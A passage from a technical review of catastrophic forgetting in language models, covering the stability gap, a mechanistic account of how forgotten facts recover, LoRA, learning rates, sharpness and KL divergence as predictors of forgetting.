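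On this account, the recovery is relearning and should need old data. De Lange and colleagues also tried plain fine-tuning, without replay, on four sets of tasks, and accuracy on the old tasks fell to zero on three of them. But the stability gap appears even when the network replays all the old data, according to *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023). *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) cites work that found it even when every task contains the same kind of data. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven also found it in reinforcement learning, in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

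Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) report a similar curve in language models in *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*. They trained OpenLlama, a model with 3 billion weights, on 50 billion words and word fragments of medical text. Its average score on four medical tests fell over the first tenth of this training, then rose above its starting level. Meanwhile, it got steadily better at predicting medical articles, so it was learning about medicine even as its test scores fell. Guo and colleagues suggest that it had temporarily become worse at following instructions. Its common-sense scores also dipped and recovered, which is consistent with that explanation. But the medical text came from a general collection of web pages, so the model may have relearned some of what it had lost by training on it.

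Invented facts avoid this problem. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a model on invented biographies and then on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, its recall of the original people collapsed, although it had learned very little about the new ones. Replay helped restore the old facts but didn't prevent the initial drop. The model still attended to the same words, and a tiny network without attention showed much the same collapse. Zucchet and colleagues therefore suspected that learning new facts had corrupted the stored ones.

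Zhou, however, saw a partial recovery without replay. As the models trained on new facts, the learned facts' lead over the control in log-odds fell until about step 100, then partly recovered. With more widely spaced checkpoints, the minimum appeared to be at step 250, where the lead was 1.1 to 1.5 nats.

### Forgetting that undoes itself

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues designed an experiment to explain this kind of recovery. They invented two groups of 2,000 people, A and B, and gave each person six facts, such as a birthplace and an employer. For each type of fact, they randomly split the possible answers into two halves, one for A and the other for B. So if anyone in A was born in Boston, nobody in B was.

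A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned both groups together until it recalled every fact. It then trained on facts about 500 new people, with no replay. The new people had answers from both halves in one version of the experiment (set C) and only from B's half in another (set B′).

Training on C made the model slowly and steadily worse at both A and B. Training on B′ barely affected B at first, but recall of A went through three phases:

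- Collapse: recall dropped quickly, well before the model had learned the new facts.
- Recovery: recall partly returned as the model learned them.
- Erosion: recall then declined slowly for the rest of the training.

In a standard transformer, recall of A fell to 53 percent by step 30, recovered to 93 percent and then declined to 75 percent. Palit and colleagues did most of their analysis on a simpler transformer with only attention layers, where recall fell to 12 percent.

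As in the birthday test, the new data can't have supplied the facts that returned, because it contained none of A's answers. Those facts must have been in the weights throughout the collapse.

### A small model of the collapse

The same three phases appear in a much smaller network, which links each question to an answer. It represents question i by a key, a list of d numbers:

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

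Here μ is a direction that all the keys share, eᵢ is a random direction specific to fact i, and both have length 1. In a real question, μ might correspond to the words "The hometown of" and eᵢ to the person's name. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how similar the keys are.

The network calculates its answer in three steps:

1. It multiplies the key by a table of weights to get a hidden state, h = W₁k.
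2. It rescales the hidden state to a fixed length, x = √d × h / ‖h‖, where ‖h‖ is the length of h. This is called normalisation, and transformers do it in every layer.
3. A second table of weights, the readout, gives each possible answer j a score, z = W₂x. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(z).

Palit and colleagues used d = 128 and α = 0.5, with 32 possible answers split into two halves of 16 and 128 facts in each set. Training on B′ cut recall of A from nearly 100 percent to 17 percent. Recall of A later rose to about 56 percent, then gradually declined.

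The collapse comes from the part that the keys share:

1. Each new fact b has an error gradient δ_b, which points in the direction that would increase its error fastest. To move the fact's hidden state the opposite way, gradient descent changes W₁ in proportion to −δ_b k_bᵀ.
2. An old fact a has the hidden state W₁kₐ, so the same change moves it in proportion to −(k_b·kₐ)δ_b.
3. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles, so the overlap k_b·kₐ is close to α for every pair of facts.
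4. Averaged over all the new facts, every old hidden state therefore moves in nearly the same way, where δ̄ is the average of the δ_b:

dhₐ/dt ≈ −α δ̄

The result matters most when the errors on the new facts push the hidden states in the same direction. At first, the network spreads its guesses about the new people over both halves of the answers. With B′, all the right answers are in B's half, so every new fact pushes the hidden states towards that half. With C, the pushes largely cancel.

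The network learns which half the answers are in well before it learns the answers themselves, because the average error affects the hidden states more strongly than each fact's own error does. With n new facts, a fact's own error affects its hidden state with weight 1/n, while the average error affects every hidden state with weight α. For 128 facts and α = 0.5, the second weight is 64 times the first.

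### Why A disappears and B doesn't

Ignoring normalisation, shifting all the hidden states by the same vector changes each answer's score by the same amount for every old fact. Suppose Boston and Denver are in A's half, Paris and Rome are in B's half, and the shift adds 3 to the scores of Paris and Rome.

| Old fact | | Boston | Denver | Paris | Rome | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
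| Person in A, from Boston | Before | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Boston |
| | After | 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 | Paris |
| Person in A, from Denver | Before | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | Denver |
| | After | 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 | Rome |
| Person in B, from Rome | Before | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | Rome |
| | After | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | Rome |

Both answers about people in A are now wrong, but Boston still scores higher than Denver for the person from Boston, and Denver still scores higher than Boston for the other person. The answer about the person in B is still right because Rome gained 3 points and no competing answer gained more. Subtracting the points each answer gained would make every answer right.

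The trained networks behaved the same way. When recall of A was at its lowest in the attention-only transformer, the model gave the right answer for 12 percent of facts, but ranked it first among the answers in A's half for 86 percent. Each half had at least 63 possible answers, so guessing within A's half would have been right less than 2 percent of the time.

The readout also has to keep its weights for A's answers. In the small network, these weights changed by only about 5 percent during the collapse, because the network soon gave A's answers almost no probability for the new people, and training then had little effect on those weights. The weights for B's half changed by more than 60 percent over the whole of fine-tuning.

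### How normalisation reverses the shift

A hidden state has a part that all the facts share and an individual part that identifies the fact. Normalisation fixes the total length, so if one part grows, the other must shrink. Suppose the individual part has length 3 and the shift adds a shared part of length 4 at right angles to it. The hidden state now has length 5, so after normalisation the individual part is three-fifths of the size it would have been without the shift.

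Early in training, the network is confidently wrong about the new people, so weakening the individual parts reduces the error on the new facts by making the network less confident in its wrong answers. Later, once the individual parts point to the right answers, weakening them increases the error, so gradient descent starts to shrink the shared part, which strengthens the individual parts again. The old facts have the same shared part, so their individual parts get stronger too.

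Palit and colleagues describe the size of the shift, s, with one equation:

ds/dt = α√d × σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Its terms work as follows:

- σ is the length of the individual part, which they assume is the same for all the new facts.
- γ_sh, the shared margin, is how much the shared direction favours the right answers to the new facts over the network's current predictions. It starts positive, because the shared direction points to the correct half. It soon falls to about zero, because that direction can't pick out an answer within the half.
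- γ_ind, the individual margin, measures the same thing for the individual parts. It is negative while they point to wrong answers and positive once they point to the right ones.
- α makes the shift faster when the keys have more in common. If α is zero, there is no common shift.
- The denominator slows the shift when the hidden state is long, because the same push then turns it less.

The sign of the bracket determines whether the shift grows or shrinks. When σ = 1, s = 2 and γ_sh = 0, a γ_ind of −1 makes the bracket 2, so the shift grows, while a γ_ind of 0.5 makes it −1, so the shift shrinks. Without normalisation, the equation is ds/dt = αγ_sh, so learning the individual facts does nothing to reverse the shift.

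A fuller version of the equation, which drops the assumption of equal lengths, matched the measured shift to within 1 percent of its range. But the calculation used margins taken from the training run itself, so the match shows that the equation includes the important forces, not that anyone could predict the recovery in advance.

Recovery is incomplete partly because the force that reverses the shift fades as the errors on the new facts disappear, which leaves some of the shift in place. The readout also learns to favour B's half, and normalisation doesn't undo that. When Palit and colleagues froze the readout, recall of A recovered to 61 percent instead of 56.

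### Erosion

The rest of the damage is specific to each fact. Two random directions in 128 dimensions aren't exactly at right angles, and typically have an overlap of about 0.09, either positive or negative. Learning a new fact therefore moves each old hidden state slightly in its own way, as well as along the common direction. These small movements add up, and no term in the equations reverses them.

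They also mix up particular facts. When the small network got a fact in A wrong, it was twice as likely to give the answer to the new fact with the most similar key as the answer to a random new fact. Facts in B are gradually forgotten too, because they share their answers with the new people and the readout adjusts to the new facts.

Preventing the collapse does not prevent the erosion. When Palit and colleagues removed the shared part of every weight change during training, recall of A never collapsed, but after 5,000 steps it was 45 percent, compared with 51 percent in ordinary training. Replaying 16 of A's 128 facts raised the lowest point in recall of the other 112 from 17 to 50 percent, but raised their final recall only from 54 to 62 percent. Relearning a few items, as in Hinton and Plaut's experiment, can undo damage that all the items share, but it does little to repair damage specific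 to each.

### Taking the mechanism apart

If this explanation is right, removing any of the three ingredients should change the course of forgetting. In the small network, it did:

| Change to the small network | Recall of A |
|---|---|
| Keys with little or nothing in common | Declines gradually, without a collapse |
| New answers from both halves | Declines gradually, without a collapse |
| No normalisation | Collapses and never recovers |

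Undoing the shift should also restore recall of A. When recall was at its lowest, removing the part of the change in W₁ that acts on μ raised it from 17 to 100 percent. After about 1,000 steps, the same removal raised recall only from 55 to 91 percent, because some facts had eroded by then.

For each type of question, Palit and colleagues calculated the average change in the transformers' scores across everyone in A since fine-tuning began, and subtracted it. This removed the collapse in the attention-only version and raised the lowest point from 53 to 99 percent in the standard one. The subtraction can't have supplied the answers, since an average over 2,000 people doesn't show which of them came from Boston.

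On its own, the shift causes only part of the collapse. Keeping only the average change lowered recall less than ordinary training did. The shift brings many old facts close to the point where recall fails, and small changes specific to each fact then make it fail.

They also looked for the weights responsible for the shift. In the attention-only transformer, restoring the weights that determine what attention passes along removed 84 percent of the shift, while restoring those that determine where the model attends removed 11 percent. This agrees with Zucchet and colleagues' earlier finding that the model still attended to the same words.

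The timing also fits the theory. The lowest point came anywhere from step 34 to step 100, depending on the learning rate and batch size, but by then the model had always learned between 36 and 44 percent of the new facts. With 125 new people instead of 500, it had learned 89 percent, so the threshold isn't fixed. In the small network, the shift peaked when γ_ind turned positive in all these conditions. The theory doesn't explain why higher learning rates make the collapse deeper.

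### The same collapse in a pretrained model

OLMo 2 1B is an open language model with about a billion weights. Nobody designed its earlier training to fit the theory, so it provides a harder test. Palit and colleagues tracked 422 facts that it already knew, such as who makes a product or where a company has its headquarters. They then trained it on one of two kinds of new facts:

- Synthetic individuals: people with invented names and randomly assigned employers, cities, nationalities and languages.
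- Real entities: real products whose manufacturers the model didn't know.

By design, none of the new answers began like the old ones. Recall of the old facts first rose from 87 to about 93 percent, because the training documents made the model more likely to give an answer at all rather than some other continuation. Recall then fell for both the synthetic individuals and the real entities. It partly returned for the synthetic individuals and later declined again, but for the real entities it kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact.

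At several points, they also edited copies of the model. The change in a weight matrix is a sum of components, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. If the shared shift dominates the change, it should be concentrated in the largest component. They removed that component from the change in each of 112 matrices. As a control, they instead removed a random component of the same size.

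| New facts | Training step | Old facts, unedited | Largest direction removed | Random direction removed | New facts, unedited | Largest direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic individuals | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real entities | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

Removing the largest direction restored many old facts, while removing a change of the same size in a random direction did nothing. The size of the change therefore doesn't explain the recovery by itself. But a random direction probably has little effect on anything the model does, so removing the second- or third-largest direction would better test whether the largest is special.

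The edit also made the model less accurate on the new facts, so it may partly undo the fine-tuning. To check, Palit and colleagues compared each edited model with an earlier, unedited version that was equally accurate on the new facts. In the last row of the table, both were 66 percent accurate on the new facts, but the edited model was 79 percent accurate on the old facts and the unedited one 72 percent. The edit's advantage is therefore 7 points rather than 24. The smaller figure matters more for whether the edit is a useful repair than for whether the facts were still stored.

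### Learning patterns and keeping old facts

Palit and colleagues think that recall didn't return with the real entities because real product names contain hints about the manufacturer, while an invented person's name contains none about their employer. For example, a car's name suggests a carmaker, so a direction shared by many products can help the model choose the manufacturer.

In the equation, this means γ_sh stays positive. Once γ_ind is positive too, the shift settles at s = σγ_sh/γ_ind. If γ_sh is almost zero, the shift nearly disappears. If σ is 1 and both margins are 0.5, the shift settles at 1 and the old facts may stay hidden.

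This suggests a conflict between learning general patterns and regaining old facts. When new facts share a pattern, the model learns them quickly. After 80 steps, it had learned 46 percent of the facts about products and only 3 percent of those about invented people. But the shared pattern also makes gradient descent more likely to keep the shift.

There is still little evidence for this conflict. The two sets also differed in other ways, including the number of facts and the kinds of question. A cleaner test would use the same invented people twice, once with random employers and once with employers that depend on their surnames. If the explanation is right, the old facts should return only when the employers are random.

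It is also unclear how often ordinary fine-tuning meets the conditions for recovery. Palit and colleagues call their small model deliberately extreme and expect recovery to be weaker with real data, though they think the collapse may be more common. They tested only one pretrained model, and even with the random facts, its recall was just 10 points higher at step 400 than at step 80.

The theory also doesn't obviously explain the earlier collapses. Synthetic biographies don't normally confine new people's answers to one half, so Palit and colleagues had to build this in. When the answers came from both halves, their transformers forgot only gradually. But recall also collapsed in the biography experiments of Zheng and colleagues and of Zucchet and colleagues, which apparently had no such split. Larger sets of new people, higher learning rates or a different kind of shift may have caused those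 collapses.

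## Do small and low-rank weight changes explain why old knowledge survives?

Old facts can be recovered only if fine-tuning left them in the weights. A common explanation for why they would remain is that fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly and in only a few directions, so most of what the model stored in pretraining stays intact. The size of a weight change is its norm, and the number of independent directions in which it acts is its rank.

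### What norm and rank measure

A layer with weights W turns an input x into Wx. The simplest way to change it is to add a table uvᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ. The new output is

(W + uvᵀ)x = Wx + (v·x)u

The output changes only if the input overlaps with v, and the change is always along u. With u = (0, 3) and v = (1, 0), the output for the input (2, 0) changes by (0, 6), and the output for (0, 5) doesn't change.

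This change has rank 1. Any weight change ΔW is a sum of such pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Here the u's are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the v's. Each σ is the strength of its piece, and r is the rank. The usual norm, √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²), equals the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the individual weights, and is 3 in the example.

A low-rank weight change should preserve old knowledge because it responds to only a few input directions, and most inputs barely overlap with them. If a layer takes 4,096-dimensional inputs and the change has rank 16, a random input has on average 16/4,096 of its squared length, or about 0.4 percent, along those directions.

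But the inputs in a language model aren't random. In the small network from *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, the keys of all the facts had one direction in common, so a rank-1 change with v along that direction affected the output for every stored fact. Such a change hid many old facts, though those whose answers came from the same half as the new facts' answers were mostly not hidden.

### Adapters

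LoRA (low-rank adaptation) limits fine-tuning to changing a layer's weights in a few directions. It freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two small matrices, B and A, whose product BA is the weight change. The developer chooses the width of B, and the rank of BA can't exceed that width. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a width of 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

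In 2020, Aghajanyan and colleagues showed that language models can be fine-tuned well even when the weights can move only within a small, randomly chosen subspace. A task can therefore be learned by changing the weights in a small number of directions, though ordinary fine-tuning may use many more.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. Higher scores in the table mean that the models retained more.

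| Training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | 0.545 | 0.617 (rank 256) |
| Instruction tuning on code | 0.414 | 0.509 (rank 64) |
| Further pretraining on mathematics | 0.613 | 0.616 (rank 256) |
| Instruction tuning on mathematics | 0.559 | 0.567 (rank 256) |

LoRA retained much more after training on code, but at rank 256 it had almost no advantage in mathematics.

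*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared models that fit the new data equally well and found that LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning, so learning less is not the only reason LoRA forgets less. At high learning rates, however, LoRA added many "intruder dimensions" (strong directions in the fine-tuned weights with no close counterpart in the original ones) and forgot more than full fine-tuning.

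Later comparisons are less favourable to LoRA. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 205 million weights on mathematics, and LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) taught three models with 3 to 4 billion weights to calculate medical scores from patient notes, then averaged the models' results on tests of mathematics, coding and following instructions.

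| Method (Lin and colleagues) | New task | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.534 | 0.692 |
| Penalty on distance from the old weights | 0.506 | 0.697 |
| LoRA | 0.181 | 0.490 |
| Averaging old and new weights | 0.198 | 0.727 |
| Less weight on words the model finds unlikely | 0.501 | 0.717 |

Most of LoRA's large deficit on the general tests comes from one model, Gemma3-4B, which fell to 0.12. Both studies also used the same low learning rate for every method, although LoRA usually needs a higher one than full fine-tuning. They therefore don't show that LoRA is worse when each method gets a suitable learning rate, but they do show that low rank alone doesn't guarantee that old knowledge survives.

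Tang and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune all the models they later repaired, and those models had still lost general ability on average. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also finds a substantial loss with plain LoRA. Penalising changes more heavily in the directions that matter most for old data reduced that loss by roughly 4 percentage points.

The choice of directions in a low-rank weight change seems to affect forgetting more than their number. *Least but not Last* (2026) splits the original weights into components ranked by strength, then trains low-rank changes starting from different parts of the ranking. Forgetting varied with the starting components, so two changes of the same rank can cause very different amounts of it.

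### Undoing part of the change

If fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly away from a good solution, moving them part of the way back might restore old skills without losing the new one. Let W₀ be the original weights and ΔW the change. Interpolation keeps a fraction α of the change:

W_α = W₀ + αΔW

Here α = 0 is the original model and α = 1 is the fine-tuned one. Suppose that in the original model, the right answer to an old question scores 2 points above its closest rival, and the right answer to a new question scores 1 point below its closest rival. Fine-tuning lowers the first margin by 3 points and raises the second by 4. If the scores change in proportion to α, then at α = 0.5 the right answer leads by 0.5 points on the old question and by 1 point on the new one. This model gets both questions right, whereas the original model gets the new one wrong and the fine-tuned model gets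 the old one wrong.

WiSE-FT, an interpolation method from 2022, was developed for image models. *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Hao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining the original and fine-tuned models reduces forgetting in language models too. However, in Lin and colleagues' experiment, averaging gave the best general score while lowering the score on the new task from 0.534 to 0.198.

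Task arithmetic adds and subtracts weight changes. A "task vector" is a model's weights after learning a task minus its weights before. If a model learned task A and then task B, subtracting B's vector should restore A. This is trivially true when the vector comes from the same training run, because the subtraction returns the weights from before B. A vector from a separate copy that learned only B provides a better test, but subtracting it restores A only if training on B changed the weights in much the same way both times.

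These methods are useful for repairing a model, but both need W₀, so they are weak evidence that the fine-tuned weights still contained the old knowledge. Interpolation does show that the old skill can survive part of the weight change.

### Rounding the weights

Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that rounding weights to 4 bits, which doesn't require the old weights, brought back knowledge that models had apparently lost through unlearning (training meant to remove chosen knowledge). Developers often store weights with fewer bits to save memory, which is called quantisation. It rounds each weight to the nearest value on a coarse grid, which has only 16 values at 4 bits.

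When rounding an unlearned model's weights brings back its old answers, that is strong evidence that the model still stored the knowledge, because rounding can't supply the answers. The usual explanation is that unlearning changed the weights so little that rounding erased the changes. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33 and weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, both values become 0.3.

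The small size of the changes explains why most weights return to their old rounded values, but it doesn't by itself explain why the knowledge returns. Suppose training raises 1,000 weights by 0.01 each, and the weights are then rounded to the nearest 0.1. If the weights are spread evenly between the rounding values, about 900 of them round to the same value as before, and the other 100 or so round to a value 0.1 higher. The total rise is still about 10, so an output that adds up these weights would shift by about as much as it did before rounding.

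Rounding can also make a weight change look sparser than it is. Mukherjee and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights, whereas supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, changes most of them. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, traced this sparsity to bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. Near 0.02, the values it can represent are about 0.0001 apart, so adding 0.000001 to a weight of 0.02 leaves it unchanged. With 32-bit numbers, the models in their experiments performed identically, but the changes were no longer sparse.

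They also found that every training method produced changes of full rank, so rank can't explain why some methods cause less forgetting. Fine-tuning could still act mainly in a few directions, though. If one piece of a change has strength 10 and the other 4,095 each have strength 0.01, the change has full rank, but 99.6 percent of its squared norm lies in a single direction. Measuring how the strength is spread across the pieces would be more informative than counting them.

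### One direction can delete a fact

Suppose a layer stores a fact by turning a key k, which represents the question, into the answer Wk. To replace the answer with y, add

ΔW = (y − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

The new output for k is Wk + (y − Wk) = y. Outputs for inputs at right angles to k stay the same. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a more refined version of this idea to edit facts in language models.

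The edit has rank 1, and its norm is the length of y − Wk divided by the length of k. If the old answer is (2, 0), the new one is (0, 2) and k has length 10, the norm is only 0.28. Yet this small, rank-1 edit erases all information about the old answer from the layer, because it replaces Wk, the layer's old output for k, with y. A full language model may still store the fact in other layers.

### Why the learning rate matters

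Training with a lower learning rate usually causes less forgetting. Lin and colleagues found that training at a rate of 0.000001 preserved most of the general ability lost at higher rates, often with similar scores on the new task. They point out that many studies reporting severe forgetting used rates 5 to 20 times as high.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found the same in a model that learned to use software tools. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, it scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on old ones. In a chemistry experiment, choosing the settings with the best new-task score raised that score by an extra 2.2 points but lowered scores on old tasks by 7.1 points.

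Joshi and colleagues measured how far the weights moved from their starting values in several ways, both absolute and relative to the size of the weights. None of these measures noticeably separated the runs that forgot catastrophically from those that didn't. This is evidence against the natural explanation that lower learning rates reduce forgetting by keeping the weights closer to where they started.

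The size of a weight change still matters when its direction is fixed. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, studied a simplified attention model in which forgetting seems to begin once the norm of a low-rank change passes a threshold. Interpolating between the original and fine-tuned weights reduces forgetting because it shrinks the change without altering its direction. Different training runs also change the weights in different directions, so one run can make a larger change than another and do less harm.

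Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each at different learning rates. Among runs with the same error on the new data, those with higher rates had lost more general ability, and their internal representations had rotated further from the original ones.

Their explanation is that doubling a step roughly doubles the rotation of the representations but less than doubles the fall in error, so larger steps cause more rotation for the same fall in error. Suppose a small step lowers the error by 10 units and rotates the representations by 1 degree, while a step twice as long lowers it by 16 units and rotates them by 2 degrees. Lowering the error by 80 units then takes eight small steps, with 8 degrees of rotation in total, or five large steps, with 10 degrees.

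Two runs can reach the same error at different distances from their starting weights. Equal error therefore doesn't rule out the size of the weight change as a trivial explanation, although Rofin and colleagues argue that it does. Joshi and colleagues' direct measurements are better evidence against that explanation.

Lower learning rates have drawbacks. According to Marek and colleagues, halving the rate roughly doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same error, and below some point, lowering it further doesn't reduce forgetting. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that lowering the rate alone reduces forgetting but leaves the model with uncompetitive accuracy on the new task. It proposes taking smaller steps on batches where the model's error is high. Lin and colleagues' best alternative to plain fine-tuning similarly gives less weight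 to words to which the model assigns low probability.

How much old ability a model loses depends on the new task. Joshi and colleagues' model could learn chemistry with almost no forgetting, but on questions from the American bar exam it gained only 7.3 points when they limited its loss of old ability to 2 points. Without that limit, it gained 23.3 points and lost about 10.

### Why longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

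The same weight change can also do more damage to one model than to another. Near a minimum of the error L on old material, moving a weight by δ raises the error by about

½hδ²

where h, the curvature, measures how steeply the error rises on either side. If δ is 0.1, the error rises by 0.05 when h is 10 and by 0.5 when h is 100. The norm of the change is the same in both cases. Researchers call the largest curvature in any direction the sharpness of the model.

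Springer and colleagues found in 2025 that longer pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning, even though it makes the model better before fine-tuning. They called this catastrophic overtraining and suggested that models become more sensitive to changes in their weights as pretraining continues.

Rofin and colleagues link this sensitivity to the pretraining learning rate, which developers normally reduce towards the end of the run. Gradient descent with learning rate η becomes unstable when the sharpness exceeds about 2/η, because each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. Lowering η therefore lets training settle in sharper regions.

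Because they couldn't calculate the sharpness of large models directly, they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured how much the predictions changed. In five language models, the same noise changed the predictions more as pretraining went on. In two of them, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, this sensitivity stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply once the learning rate fell. SmolLM3 also began to forget much more in fine-tuning when the learning rate fell.

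This timing is suggestive, but Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove causation. Developers often also change the training data in the last phase of pretraining, which might have contributed.

A rival explanation is that a heavily trained model has no room left. As described earlier, Marek and colleagues' nearly full model could only learn Spanish by getting worse at English. But they also pretrained models with 6 million weights at different learning rates until all had the same error on English, then fine-tuned them until all had the same error on Spanish. Models pretrained at higher rates forgot less. These models had the same number of weights and were equally good at English, so a difference in spare room is unlikely to explain the result. Both explanations may be right, and lack of room may matter most in small models trained on a lot of text.

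### How far the answers move

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measure that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best one they found was how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from its original answers. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y) / π(y))

where π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives to an answer y, and π(y) is the fine-tuned model's. It is zero if the probabilities are the same, and large if the fine-tuned model has nearly abandoned answers that the original favoured.

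They tested it on a small network that had to indicate whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, for example, "8" was also acceptable. The table shows two ways of reaching 99 percent accuracy.

| Model | Probability of "4" | Probability of "8" | Probability of "7" | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
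| Keeps its preference | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Learns to answer "8" | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 2.74 |

Reinforcement learning tends to produce the middle row because it samples the model's own answers and makes the successful ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning produces the bottom row if the examples always give "8".

The network had also learned to recognise items of clothing, and Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much of that skill it lost. The next table shows how well each measure predicted this loss, as the share of the variation in the loss that a fitted curve explained.

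| Measure (Shenfeld and colleagues) | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL with the two models swapped | 0.93 |
| Largest strength σ₁ of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance for the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

The experimenters then trained the network on the set of correct labels that minimised KL divergence, and it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than the correlations alone because it comes from changing the divergence on purpose.

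In their language models, KL accounted for only 71 percent of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, which means a straight line would account for about 27 percent of the variation. A larger KL sometimes went with less forgetting, though each estimate used only 100 examples.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning ends at the fully successful solution closest to the original model. But the theorem measures closeness using KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicts forgetting. The direction that predicts best is infinite if the solution gives zero probability to a wrong answer that the original model sometimes gave. The difference may matter little in practice, since both directions predicted forgetting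 well in the small network.

Joshi and colleagues dispute the wider claim that models keep old abilities because they learn from their own answers. In chemistry and tool use, supervised fine-tuning with well-chosen settings did about as well as a method that trains on the model's own answers, although it did worse on the bar exam. This doesn't refute the link with KL, since the gentler settings may also have changed the model's answers less. Joshi and colleagues listed weight distance and new-task error among the possible warning signs, but not KL.

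Nobody yet knows why the amount a model changes on a new task predicts how much it forgets about unrelated old ones. Shenfeld and colleagues mention limited capacity and interference between representations as possible explanations.

### What predicts whether old knowledge can be recovered?

On current evidence, KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting better than the norm or rank of the weight change does, though only moderately well in language models. But it can't by itself predict whether forgotten knowledge can be recovered. In the hundred-question network, setting g to 0 produces the same outputs as setting all the a's to 0, so any measure based on outputs has the same value in both cases, even though only the first change is easy to undo.

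The norm and rank of a weight change don't determine whether old knowledge survives either. Changing g from 1 to 0 has norm 1, while setting all hundred a's from 0.05 to 0 has norm 0.5, yet the second change destroys more. Multiplying every weight in a layer by 0.5 is a change of the same rank as the layer, often full rank, but doubling the weights undoes it completely. The rank-1 edit to a single fact, by contrast, leaves nothing of that fact in the layer to recover.

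A more promising measure is how much of the damage the old items share. A small correction can restore many items if fine-tuning moved all their representations in the same way, but if it moved each one differently, the correction has to contain about as much information as the knowledge it restores. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, removing the strongest direction of each weight change restored many old facts. In the same paper, higher learning rates deepened the collapse that later reversed, so some of the extra forgetting at high rates may be recoverable.

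Joshi and colleagues' results also hint that the models kept much of their knowledge but became worse at producing usable answers. Most of the loss was in tests where the model had to write code, work through mathematics or respond to requests, while scores on multiple-choice tests stayed fairly stable. But the two sets of tests covered different abilities, so Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same ability in both formats.

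Shenfeld, Joshi, Rofin and their colleagues all compared possible causes of forgetting by how far old scores fell, which doesn't show how much of each loss was recoverable. Researchers could adapt the biography experiment to measure this. They would fine-tune many copies of the model at different learning rates, with and without LoRA, and select copies whose scores on the old people had fallen equally far. They would then retrain each selected copy on 100 of the old birthdays and test it on the rest. If norm, rank or KL predicted how many of the other birthdays a copy recovered, it would be a measure of recoverability as well as forgetting.

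## Why does a network improve on an old task before it comes round again?

In most of the experiments so far, a network learned some material once and then trained on something else. But training can also return to the same material many times, as when a developer runs through a small dataset repeatedly. The network then forgets and relearns each item several times, and sometimes it begins to improve on an item before it returns to it.

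### Forgetting slows with practice

Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, taught a network ten tasks about pictures of coloured shapes, such as deciding whether a picture contains a red object. They added one task at a time, drew half the training examples from the newest task and half from the earlier ones, and trained until the network got 95 percent right on every task. The effort needed to bring an old task back to this standard fell roughly as a power law, so each doubling of the number of times the network had trained on the task cut the effort by about the same fraction.

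To measure forgetting separately, they copied the network at each stage and trained the copy on the new task alone. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right, so they wrote accuracy as 0.5 + 0.5m, where m is the strength of the memory, and fitted a curve to its decline:

m = αe^(−βt)

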